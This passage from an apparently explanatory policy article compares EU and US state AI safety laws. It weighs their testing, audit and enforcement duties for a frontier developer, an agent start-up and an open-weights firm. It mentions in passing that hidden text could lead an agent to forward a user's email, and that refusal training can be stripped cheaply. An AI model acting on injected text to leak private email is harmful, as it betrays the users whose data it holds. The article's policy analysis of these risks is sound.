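|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Safety framework, evaluations and, in most cases, outside testers | Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and appoint a representative in the EU |
| California and New York frontier laws | Publish a framework, summarise its tests and report incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
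| Illinois, from 2028 | Independent audit every year | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Must outsiders test this product before release? | Yes, unless a Code exception applies | No | No, unless it signs the Code |

**The frontier developer** already does most of this voluntarily if it resembles OpenAI or Anthropic. Its main incentive to take the duties seriously is the EU's 3% fine, which would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If it had not signed the Code, it could try to satisfy the EU with internal tests alone. Neither the EU nor California requires official approval before the model is released.

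**The start-up** faces almost no safety duties, although its agent can read private email and spend money. The EU's high-risk rules could apply if the start-up adapted its agent to screen job applicants, but the EU postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July. Even then, the start-up could usually assess its own product. The AI Act entitles it to technical information from its model supplier, but this information can't replace testing the agent.

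The start-up could hire one of California's designated organisations once they exist, mainly to reassure customers and strengthen its defence in a lawsuit. It would be wise to run a simpler test first, such as the one with dummy accounts described at the start, because no law will require it to check whether hidden text can make the agent forward someone's email.

The Singapore company's duties depend heavily on where lawmakers set the threshold. Its model exceeds the EU's computing threshold but not California's. If its next model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, California's basic duties would apply, such as publishing a short report at release, but the company's revenue would still be too low for it to need a framework. If another firm offered the model as a public chatbot in China, that firm would have to assess it under Chinese rules.

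Releasing the weights for free doesn't exempt the company from the EU's systemic-risk duties. The maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its revenue ($9 million). The Commission could have trouble collecting it if the company had no staff or assets in Europe. An order to withdraw the model wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

Someone who removes the model's safeguards would probably have no duty to test the result either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on its maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusal training takes a tiny fraction of that.

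### The gaps that would remain

For the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, the American state laws mostly give legal force to safety frameworks that already exist. The four companies without a framework are French or Chinese. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, so the law could cover it if it trains a large enough model, but a California prosecutor would have trouble enforcing the law against a company based in China.

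Outside testing could increase more. The EU Code may lead Mistral to commission some if its models cross the EU threshold. xAI has signed the relevant chapter but named no testers for Grok 4.1. The public might not hear about these tests, because the Code lets companies send full reports to the AI Office and publish much less.

The laws would change very little for agents. No law described here would require Perplexity or HubSpot to provide the information missing from the 2025 agent index for Comet and Breeze. The main model suppliers have duties, but these apply to their models, so there would be no general duty to have even Claude or ChatGPT tested as a finished agent. California's experts want baseline standards for all AI companies, which could cover agent developers if the legislature writes them that way.

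The laws also do little about developers that ignore bad results. The EU can order a company to reduce a serious risk, and the FRONTIER Act would require the licensed assessors to recommend repairs and check them. AB 1405 requires an auditor to suggest a remedy for each weakness where appropriate, but it doesn't require the company to adopt the remedy or tell anyone that it hasn't.
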